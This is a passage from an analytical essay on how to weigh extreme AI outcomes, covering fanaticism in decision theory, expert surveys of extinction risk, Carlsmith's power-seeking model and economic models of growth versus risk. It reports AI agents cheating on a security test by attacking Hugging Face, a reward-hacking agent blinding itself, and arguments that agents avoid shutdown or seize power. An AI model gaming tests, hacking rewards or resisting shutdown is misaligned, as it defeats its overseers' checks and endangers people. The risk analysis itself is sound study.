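The most natural reason to refuse an exchange is that value has a maximum and the woman is already near it. If value has a maximum, though, the worth of an action depends on things the action cannot affect. On the bounded scale used earlier, *n* / (*n* + 10 billion) for *n* happy lives, adding 10 billion lives raises the score by about 0.17 if 10 billion already exist, but by less than 0.0001 if a trillion do. So the importance of saving humanity would fall by a factor of about 1,700 if astronomers discovered a trillion happy aliens in a distant galaxy.

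A maximum can also lead to extreme caution. Suppose the value of 10¹⁰ years of happiness is already very close to the maximum. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Someone with such a scale could prefer the first gamble, giving up nearly all the possible years of happiness to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

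Averaging people's welfare instead of adding it up is another way to keep large populations from dominating the calculation. If ten billion people each have a welfare of 1, someone who cares about the average would rather raise them all to 2 than create any number of new people at 1.5. But Tarsney and Thomas (2020) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that this preference can reverse once the average includes a large population that the choice doesn't affect. If there are also a quadrillion animals with a welfare of zero, creating 100 billion people at 1.5 increases the average by more than raising the original ten billion to 2 would.

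One could also ignore very small probabilities, but this is hard to do consistently, because even a likely outcome consists of many more specific outcomes that are each very unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range, except to break ties, but any cut-off still has odd effects. If the threshold is one in 100,000, saving one life with a probability just above it is at least as good as creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it.

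These problems don't make timidity untenable, because fanaticism has problems too. A St Petersburg ticket with prizes in utility is better than any prize it can yield. Whatever the player wins, she would swap it for a new ticket, so she can know in advance that the result will disappoint her. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every form of fanaticism either has this consequence or breaks an even more obvious rule, that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

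### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count objections to fanaticism among the strongest objections to this view, according to a forum post that summarises a Global Priorities Institute working paper by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson. One of their replies is that fanaticism may be right, and they cite Wilkinson's paper in support.

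*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a donor with $2,000. She can prevent one death from malaria for certain, or pay for research on computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter that Wilkinson expects to be common in the far future. The research has a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. By expected value, she should fund the research even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰, although she will almost certainly have let someone die for nothing. Wilkinson admits that this goes against his own intuition.

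He thinks the intuition deserves little trust because people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These errors mostly consist of ignoring differences in probability, as people also do when they treat one in a billion and one in a trillion as equally negligible.

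Wilkinson defends fanaticism by pointing to the problems with rejecting it, and he doesn't assume expected value. He starts with a chain of attractive trades like the devil's. He then argues that people who reject fanaticism must either rank two gambles differently when only the scale of the payoffs has changed, or treat an absurdly small difference in probability as decisive. They must also let what they should do today depend on events in ancient Egypt, which nobody can change. And they must often decline to rank one gamble above another even though they know they would rank it higher after learning more, whatever they learned.

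That is a strong case against particular ways of avoiding fanaticism, but it doesn't remove the reason for wanting to avoid it. Someone who finds both the Egyptian example and the one-in-10¹⁰⁰ gamble absurd may reasonably conclude that nobody yet has a satisfactory theory.

### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney tries to distinguish ordinary gambles from Pascal's mugging with a much weaker rule than expected value, based on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every possible payoff, it gives at least as good a chance of doing at least that well, and for some payoff a better chance. For example, one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing on tails, while another pays $2 if the same coin lands tails and nothing on heads. Both give a 50% chance of at least $1, but only the second gives any chance of $2, so it dominates, even though the first pays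 more on heads.

Almost all decision theorists agree that people should reject dominated options. Tarsney goes further, proposing that rationality requires nothing else, so any option that isn't dominated is permissible. This initially seems to allow far too much. For example, nobody would have to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving 10, because the second option gives a slightly better chance of saving at least one.

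He fills the gap with background uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about how much value there will be whatever one chooses. In one example, Methuselah, the only conscious being in the universe, can have either 100 years of happy life for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500 years. Neither option dominates. The example then adds a magic box that will give him a random number of happy or unhappy years, often in the thousands, whichever option he picks.

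The certain 100 years make the difference to whether Methuselah reaches a given total only if the box leaves him less than 100 years short of it. The 1,500 years make the difference if the box leaves him up to 1,500 years short, a range fifteen times as wide, but he has only a 10% chance of getting them. If the box is about equally likely to leave him anywhere in that range, the gamble is about one and a half times as likely to make the difference. The same holds for every total he might hope to reach, so the gamble now dominates. Tarsney thinks that people who care about all the value in the universe are in Methuselah's position, because they have little idea how much there is.

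Under enough background uncertainty, dominance therefore comes close to expected value for ordinary gambles. Tarsney considers someone who is 95% sure that the background value is within 500 lives of zero. An action has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two lives. Expected value favours the action if the chance of saving two lives is above 25%, and dominance requires it if that chance is above about 25.2%. If the action could save 2,000 lives instead, expected value favours it at any chance above 0.025%, but dominance requires it only above about 0.3%, a threshold about twelve times as high.

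When the prize is astronomical, the lowest probability at which someone must gamble on it depends on the background uncertainty and hardly at all on the size of the prize. If that uncertainty is on the scale of a billion lives, nobody has to give up saving one life for a chance below about one in a billion of saving 10⁵² lives or more. The threshold rises with the number of lives that could be saved for certain, so against a million certain lives it would be about one in a thousand. But Tarsney thinks the real uncertainty is probably much larger than a billion lives, which would lower the threshold and require people to take more long shots.

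Tarsney's rule is odd in the same way as timidity, because what someone must do on Earth can depend on doubts about beings in galaxies they will never reach. Tarsney replies that Methuselah's box makes this intelligible. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to leave two options unranked whenever neither dominates the other, and would use dominance only when expected value fails.

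### When both the gain and the loss are unlimited

The most important of those cases for superintelligence combines an unlimited gain with an unlimited loss. The problem appears when a coin toss decides whether a player plays an ordinary St Petersburg game, with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on, or its mirror image, with losses of the same sizes. In the sum for the expected value, each prize now adds 1/2 and each loss subtracts 1/2.

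If we alternate prizes and losses as we add them, the total keeps returning to zero. If we add two prizes for every loss, the total rises by 1/2 with each group of three and goes to infinity. If we add two losses for every prize, it goes to minus infinity. All three calculations include every prize and every loss exactly once. Since we have no reason based on the game to prefer one order over another, the expected value is undefined.

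Better odds don't solve the problem. Suppose the player has a 99% chance of playing the game with prizes and a 1% chance of playing the one with losses. Each prize then adds 0.99 to the sum and each loss subtracts 0.01. But we can still add the terms in an order that takes a hundred losses for every prize, and the total falls by 0.01 with each round, without end.

Expected value cannot settle whether to build superintelligence if both the possible gain and the possible loss are unlimited. If only one is unlimited, it outweighs the other however small its probability, so expected value favours building when the gain is unlimited and refraining when the loss is. Assuming that only one is unlimited therefore settles the question before any probabilities are estimated.

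Extinction alone may not be an unlimited loss, because it destroys only the value of the future humanity would otherwise have had. The loss could be unlimited only if that value has no upper limit even without superintelligence, or if some outcome is worse than extinction, such as suffering with no maximum scale.

Part of the argument still holds if options are compared by stochastic dominance. In one of Tarsney's examples, the first option has a 9% chance of an infinite loss and a 1% chance of an infinite gain, while the second has a 1% chance of the loss and a 9% chance of the gain. Both expected values are undefined, but the second option dominates. A safety measure that makes disaster less likely and success more likely, with no other downside, is therefore worth taking even with infinite stakes. Dominance doesn't settle whether to build superintelligence, though. Building raises the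 chance of both the infinite gain and the infinite loss, so neither building nor refraining dominates.

With finite stakes, the expected value can be calculated again. If building superintelligence has probability *p* of a gain *X* and probability *q* of a loss *Y*, both measured relative to not building it, then its expected value is *pX* − *qY*, which is positive only if *X*/*Y* is greater than *q*/*p*.

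| Probability of gain | Gain | Probability of loss | Loss | Expected value of building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 | +50 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 5% | 1,000,000 | +50,000 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 5% | 3,000,000 | −50,000 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 20% | 1,000,000 | −100,000 |

Multiplying both payoffs by a thousand multiplies the expected value by a thousand, but building is still the better choice. Tripling only the loss, or quadrupling its probability, makes not building the better choice. Higher stakes make it more important to choose correctly, and they make ordinary costs and benefits look small by comparison, but they don't show which choice is correct.

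### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman described a version of the problem that has only losses. He called his result a dismal theorem. Under its assumptions, there is no limit to how much present consumption people should give up to guarantee themselves one more unit of consumption in the future.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster. If it comes, it has a 1/2 chance of cutting consumption to half of today's level, a 1/4 chance of cutting it to a quarter, a 1/8 chance of cutting it to an eighth, and so on. One common formula gives a consumption level *C*, as a share of today's, a utility of −1/*C*. The outcomes then score −2, −4, −8 and so on, and the disaster contributes

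0.01 × (−1 − 1 − 1 − …) = −∞.

This is the St Petersburg game with unbounded losses instead of unbounded gains. Weitzman's theorem is about the expected value of an extra unit of consumption, but expected total utility diverges here too.

Weitzman's result depends on a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its size increases. If each further halving of consumption were one-eighth as likely as the last, instead of half as likely, both sums would be finite. He argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when people estimate the risk of unprecedented events from limited data. He also assumed that the harm from losing consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, and that people can buy a unit of consumption that they will still have in the worst outcomes. This last assumption fits extinction badly, since nobody would be left to consume it.

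William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only under special conditions and that it implies an implausible dread of very low consumption. People don't behave as if death were infinitely bad. If a worker accepts an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying for $1,000 in wages, then 10,000 such workers accept one expected death for $10 million, a large but finite sum. Society also can't pay more than it has, so its total willingness to pay is finite even if the first unit of safety seems worth any price.

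Weitzman had anticipated part of this objection. His theorem includes a limit based on the value people place on avoiding death, and the answer grows without bound only as that limit is relaxed. A cost-benefit analysis can therefore depend mostly on the limit, which nobody can measure well. Wages for dangerous jobs can't be used to set it for extinction, because they show how people value a small chance of their own death while everyone else survives. The objection defeats the claim that society should spend without limit on safety, but it doesn't show how much spending would be reasonable.

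### Whether the stakes argument needs tiny probabilities

Many advocates of the stakes argument reply that puzzles about tiny probabilities don't apply to it, because the risk they are worried about isn't tiny. Ord, for example, put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the hundred years from 2020 at one in six, and few people would call it fanatical to guard against a danger that likely.

This is a good reply about the danger itself, but an action's value depends on how much it changes the probability, and that change can be tiny even when the danger is large. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 10,000. It saves 800,000 living people in expectation, at $1,250 each, which is a quarter of GiveWell's estimated cost of saving a life with bed nets. A donor who gives $5,000 pays for one part in 200,000 of the programme, so she has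 about one chance in two billion of preventing extinction.

Her gift seems unlikely to make a difference, even though the programme seems worth funding. But if every donor ignored a chance that small, the programme would get no money. This suggests that people shouldn't dismiss a small contribution to a worthwhile joint effort as they would dismiss the mugger's promise. Petra Kosonen goes further in a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, arguing that the case for the far future holds even if people do discount very small probabilities.

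If advocates can raise the probability of an astronomically good future by much more than Tarsney's threshold, people who care about the total value in the universe should favour doing so, with no appeal to fanaticism. But if advocates can raise it only by something like one in 10³⁰, people may reasonably prefer to do good that is certain. Advocates who rely on this reply therefore need evidence that the danger is likely and that their actions would reduce it, because they can no longer make up for a tiny probability by adding more future lives to the calculation.

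## How probable the extreme outcomes are said to be

Most estimates of the danger come from people who work on AI. The best recent survey of these people is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run the survey four times since 2016. The researchers answered this round in December 2024, before the AI agents of 2026 and the trouble some of them caused.

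### What the researchers answered

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts asked how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, each put to different people, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave one of at least 25%.

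The question covers disempowerment as well as death, so it might include a future in which everyone lives comfortably but machines run the world forever. Headlines tend to leave out disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that, after the 2023 round, headlines reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

A quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The spread is a good reason not to treat 10% as a consensus, but about three quarters of the researchers still gave at least 1%.

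AI Impacts also asks about good outcomes. Respondents divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers from the 2016 round of 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. (Medians needn't add up to 100%.) The median for extremely good outcomes was four times the median for extremely bad ones, but the three outcomes in between, which Hawking's "best, or the worst" leaves out, got more than both extremes together.

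Many researchers take both extremes seriously. In the 2023 round, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad, but almost half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

### Who answers

When nine in ten people don't reply to a survey, those who do may be more worried than the rest. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives reasons to doubt that this explains the 2023 results. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Only about a tenth said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who had given the matter little or very little thought had the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%.

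This is good evidence that activists didn't produce the result. It also means that many of the estimates came from people who said they had barely considered the question. Knowing how AI systems work doesn't make them experts on how a civilisation might end. Researchers at frontier developers, who may know more about the newest systems, are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less than they used to.

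Who chooses to take part can greatly affect a survey's results if the organiser doesn't guard against it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of an audience at Harvard, taken before the event began. Their median was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median on nearly the same question in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and the organisers had also changed the question's wording slightly.

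### Forecasters and insiders

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament compared experts with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting political and economic events. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, a figure that IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* repeats. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of debate between the two groups hardly narrowed the gap.

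Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions resolved within months or a few years, and nobody knows whether their skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away. The experts may have overrated the importance of their own subject. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters about AI every month, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Forecasts that can be checked within a few years may show which group predicts AI better, but they can't show which is right about extinction.

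Another panel gave higher probabilities for a lesser harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, whereas extinction would kill about 8 billion people.

Insiders have given higher estimates than most forecasters. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade". In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that no data support the figure, but she also misstates it as a forecast for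 2030. The error matters because, if the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be only about 4% over four.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of an extreme outcome at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss. Both spoke in an interview series by the non-profit Palisade Research, described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative, with safety staff overrepresented. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that the Irving statement it cites has no time limit. It also reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance at 70% within three years if there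 is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

### What such a number can mean

An insurer who says that a house has a 1% chance of burning down can point to thousands of similar houses. Nobody can do this for superintelligence, because it has never existed. An estimate of 10% for an extreme outcome expresses how strongly someone expects it. Geoffrey Hinton thinks 10% within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also says that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The two statements are compatible, but the second is a reason to be wary of quoting the first as a measurement.

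Small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. In the 2024 survey, the researchers' median date for machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every *occupation*, the date was 2098. The gap was even wider in 2023, at 69 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. The three versions of the extinction question gave similar answers in 2023, with medians of 5% or 10%, so those answers may be more robust than the dates.

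Pollsters can also misreport what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict what share of the panel would later say that AI had progressed rapidly by 2030, and their average answer was 23%. *Introducing LEAP* at first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after readers complained.

A forecast may already take into account how people will respond to the danger. A reader of Hanania suggested that some optimists expect governments to restrict AI in time. Someone who gives a 1% chance of disaster for that reason may agree with someone who gives 30% assuming governments do nothing. Quoting the 1% as an argument against restrictions would then be a mistake.

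### Whether the arguments support the numbers

One way to get a probability without past cases is to break the danger into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report on the chance of catastrophe by 2070, giving each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building powerful AI that plans and pursues goals becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
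| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has lost all power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities for the steps is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues against the instrumental convergence thesis, the usual support for the third and fourth steps. The thesis holds that agents with very different goals would all seek power because power helps with almost anything. If Thorstad persuaded someone to cut the probabilities of both steps to a tenth of Carlsmith's figures, the product would fall to about 0.05%.

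Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals. But he writes that money is useful for most of his own goals, and he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support the fear of catastrophe, the thesis must be that many AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

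Some advocates think that flawed training would produce such systems. In one well-known case, developers rewarded an agent for having few dry tomatoes in view, and it put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. Thorstad replies that such examples mostly involve very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone cancer to speed up the search for a cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

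A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it will do when pursuing a goal. SMARTmania reports that in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, largely to learn how the test was scored and cheat on it. The attack shows that much more capable systems can also cheat on a large scale. But cheating on a test is far from seeking control of humanity, and Thorstad can fairly ask for an argument that connects the two.

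In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support part of the argument that extreme outcomes are probable with a mathematical proof. In a simplified version, an agent can either be switched off permanently or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever it prefers. If four different rewards are assigned to the four states, counting "off" as one, in every possible way, "off" gets the highest reward in only a quarter of the assignments. In the other three quarters, a patient agent does better by avoiding shutdown. In general, most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping more options open.

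Thorstad answers with a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. It replaces the single "off" state with, say, thirty connected states in which the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. The highest reward now lands in Dreamland in 30 shuffles out of 33, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to count sheep for ever. If that conclusion is right, the danger has an easy fix. But if it is silly, because a sensible agent would see that the thirty states are much the same, counting states is a poor guide to behaviour in the original case too.

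He adds that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. And "power" in the proof means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, which could include helping people.

These are strong objections to treating the proof as a reason to expect catastrophe. They undermine any 10% estimate that rests mainly on the idea that almost any goal leads to a takeover. They don't show that catastrophe is unlikely, since a conclusion can be true even when the leading arguments for it fail, and some routes to disaster, such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus, don't require a power-seeking machine.

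### Whether policy can do without a number

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that such probabilities should not guide policy at all. In an earlier essay, they argued that forecasters have no similar past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from, such as the one used to predict an asteroid's path. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which looks more precise than it is when written as a percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that make society more resilient whichever forecast turns out to be right.

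AI Impacts agrees that the researchers' guesses are rough and probably not very reliable, but replies that policy is a bet on the future whether or not anyone states the odds. Suppose a measure costs $8 billion and would halve the chance of extinction. At $5,000 a life, GiveWell's figure for bed nets, the measure is worth buying if it saves at least 1.6 million people alive today in expectation. It does so if the chance of extinction without it is at least 0.04%. A government that refuses because nobody knows the chance is acting as if it were below 0.04%.

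This is a reply to people who treat uncertainty about the probability as a reason to do nothing. It works less well against Narayanan and Kapoor, because a government can choose resilient measures without settling on one probability. A rough range is often enough anyway. Another reader of Hanania, for example, thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction called for much the same response.

A shared estimate of the danger doesn't produce agreement about the remedy either. In the 2024 survey, 34% of researchers were most optimistic about a faster pace of AI development, 34% about a slower one and 29% about the current one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys are separate, so the difference doesn't show that researchers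 changed their minds.

### Counting only people now alive

The expected number of deaths is the probability of extinction multiplied by the eight billion people alive. The last two columns show the value of lowering each probability by a tenth, for example from 10% to 9%.

| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths | Lives saved by lowering it by a tenth | Value at $5,000 a life |
|---|---|---|---|
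| 10% | 800 million | 80 million | $400 billion |
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million | $40 billion |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 80,000 | $400 million |

Hubinger's estimate fits the first row. The survey's 10% doesn't quite, because it includes disempowerment, which people might survive.

If each probability covers ten years, the first row comes to 80 million expected deaths a year, more than the roughly 60 million people who now die each year from all causes. The second row comes to 8 million a year, over ten times the number who die of malaria (about 600,000). At either probability, extinction from AI is among the world's most urgent problems if people can reduce the risk, and this conclusion doesn't depend on counting future generations or accepting fanaticism.

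At 0.01% per decade, expected deaths are 80,000 a year, far fewer than malaria causes. The two are equal at about 0.075% per decade. Spending $400 million to lower even the 0.01% risk by a tenth would be as good a use of money as bed nets. But ranking superintelligence above malaria at that probability requires counting people who don't exist yet or showing that the risk is unusually cheap to reduce.

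## How economists weigh faster growth against extinction

Stopping AI to prevent extinction would mean giving up whatever AI could have added to living standards. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones built two simple models to work out how large an extinction risk that gain could justify. His answer depends mainly on how much people gain from getting richer once they are already well off, and on whether AI would also lengthen their lives.

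### How long to run the AI

In Jones's example, advanced AI makes consumption per person (what people spend on goods and services) grow by 10% a year, but each year of running it carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. A planner chooses how many years to run it to maximize the whole population's expected utility. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk occur at once. If humanity survives, consumption per person stays at its new level forever.

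Call the growth rate *g*, the yearly risk *δ* and the number of years *T*. Consumption rises from *c*₀ to *c*₀ exp(*gT*), where exp is the exponential function, and humanity survives with probability exp(−*δT*). If *u*(*c*) is the utility of a year of life at consumption *c*, and death scores zero, the planner chooses *T* to maximise

exp(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀ exp(*gT*)).

To compare lives with consumption, Jones uses American estimates that value a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years they have left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. The expected deaths from one more year of AI are therefore equivalent to losing 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption, while the AI adds 10%, so it is worth running at first. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and the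 planner should stop the AI when a year of life is worth *g*/*δ* = 10 years' consumption.

If the risk were 2% a year, the loss would be 12% and the planner would never start. The break-even risk is about 1.7%. Nobody can measure the danger precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%, and Jones describes both figures as "completely made up".

### Why riches stop justifying risk

How much richer people must get before a year of life is worth ten years' consumption depends on the utility function. Set today's consumption at 1, and suppose first that utility is logarithmic:

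*u*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*.

With this function, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals *u*(*c*). It reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, which means that consumption has risen about 55-fold. At 10% growth a year, this takes 40 years. The planner accepts a 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33%, chance of extinction along the way in exchange for a 67% chance of reaching that level of consumption.

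Now suppose that utility has a ceiling:

*u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*.

Today's consumption again scores 6, but no amount of consumption can score more than 7. A year of life is now worth 7*c* − 1 years of consumption, which reaches 10 when *c* is 1.57. The planner stops after four and a half years. By then people are 57% richer, and the planner has accepted a 4% risk of extinction.

Doubling consumption raises this second score from 6 to 6.5, and doubling it again adds only 0.25. On the logarithmic scale, every doubling adds 0.69, however rich people already are. Extinction reduces the score to zero in both cases. So when utility has a ceiling, the planner soon has almost nothing to gain from further growth but could still lose nearly the maximum score. Even infinite consumption, compared with staying at today's level forever, would justify an extinction risk of at most one in seven, because a six-in-seven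 chance of scoring 7 gives an expected score of 6, the same as today's.

Economists use a number, here called the curvature, to describe how fast extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility has a curvature of 1, the function 7 − 1/*c* has a curvature of 2, and any curvature above 1 puts a ceiling on utility. Jones finds a curvature of 1 or less unappealing, because a planner offered infinite consumption would then accept any risk short of certain extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2026) report in *The Economics of p(doom)* that most studies of how people handle ordinary risks and savings also point to a curvature above 1. But they warn that nobody knows whether a number estimated from such choices also describes how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

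By the same arithmetic, rich people would accept less risk than poor people. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years' consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13. If the risk of extinction were 1% a year, the poorer person would want to run the AI for longer than the average American would, and the richer person wouldn't want to run it at all.

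### When AI also lengthens lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The planner discounts the future at 1% a year, after allowing for births. The table shows the highest risk of extinction the planner would accept.

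| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a curvature of 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%, half of the one in seven above, because ordinary growth would eventually bring half the benefit anyway.

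Halving the death rate justifies far more extinction risk than infinite wealth does. The ceiling on the utility of consumption doesn't limit the value of longer life, and Jones points out that longer life and extinction risk are measured in the same units, since both concern the chance of being alive. With deaths and discounting each at 1% a year, a person's future is worth 1/0.02, or 50, undiscounted years. Cutting deaths to 0.5% raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth 50 years, so longer life alone justifies an extinction risk of up to 25%.

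In Jones's model, people who care more about the distant future accept less extinction risk if AI brings only wealth, but more if it also halves the death rate. With infinite consumption, cutting the discount rate from 1% to −0.45% (it can be negative because it allows for births) lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same cut raises it from 30% to 91%. The birth rate is fixed in this model, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever, and the planner counts all the extra people. Jones also gives a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, in which doubling lifespans doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50%. If the Earth could hold only so many people, longer lives would mean fewer births and most of this gain would disappear.

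Jones leaves out some reasons for caution. His planner can't spend money on safety or wait for the danger to fall. The planner also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equally bad as the certain death of 10% of people, although many people think the first is worse. Tom Houlden's extension of the paper, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds the option of pausing, and in his corrected calculations of August 2025, a pause is best for some settings.

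### What to spend on reducing the risk

In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) compares AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. During the pandemic, the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so Jones asks whether a similar effort would be worthwhile. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 5% of GDP.

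That figure is the value of removing the whole risk, so how much to spend depends on how much of the risk the money would remove. In most of the cases Jones tried, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified, even with no weight on future generations, but the amount varied widely. According to the investment blog post *Preventing the terminator scenario*, the paper's results include spending 5.9% of GDP a year if the measures cut the risk by only a fifth, and 29.5% if the planner also counts future generations.

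Suppose each American paid $1,000 a year towards AI safety for ten years, a little over 1% of GDP. The $10,000 would be worth paying if it lowered each person's chance of dying by a tenth of a percentage point. For 340 million Americans, the programme would cost $3.4 trillion. If the danger threatens everyone on Earth, the programme would save 8 million lives in expectation, at $425,000 each. That is well below what American governments are willing to spend to save one of their own citizens, but it is 85 times GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life with bed nets. Jones's test can show that a country should spend more on AI safety than it does, but not that AI safety is the best use of the money.

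The weaker conclusion may be enough for a government. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending against catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the value of all future generations, because doing so would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

### A much stricter limit

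The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask how much risk a planner should accept from AI that can do all economically valuable work. They break the danger into four probabilities: that such AI arrives, that it takes over the main decisions, that its goals are harmful from the start and, if they aren't, that they become harmful later and nobody can correct them. If each is 50%, the chance of catastrophe is

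0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 19%.

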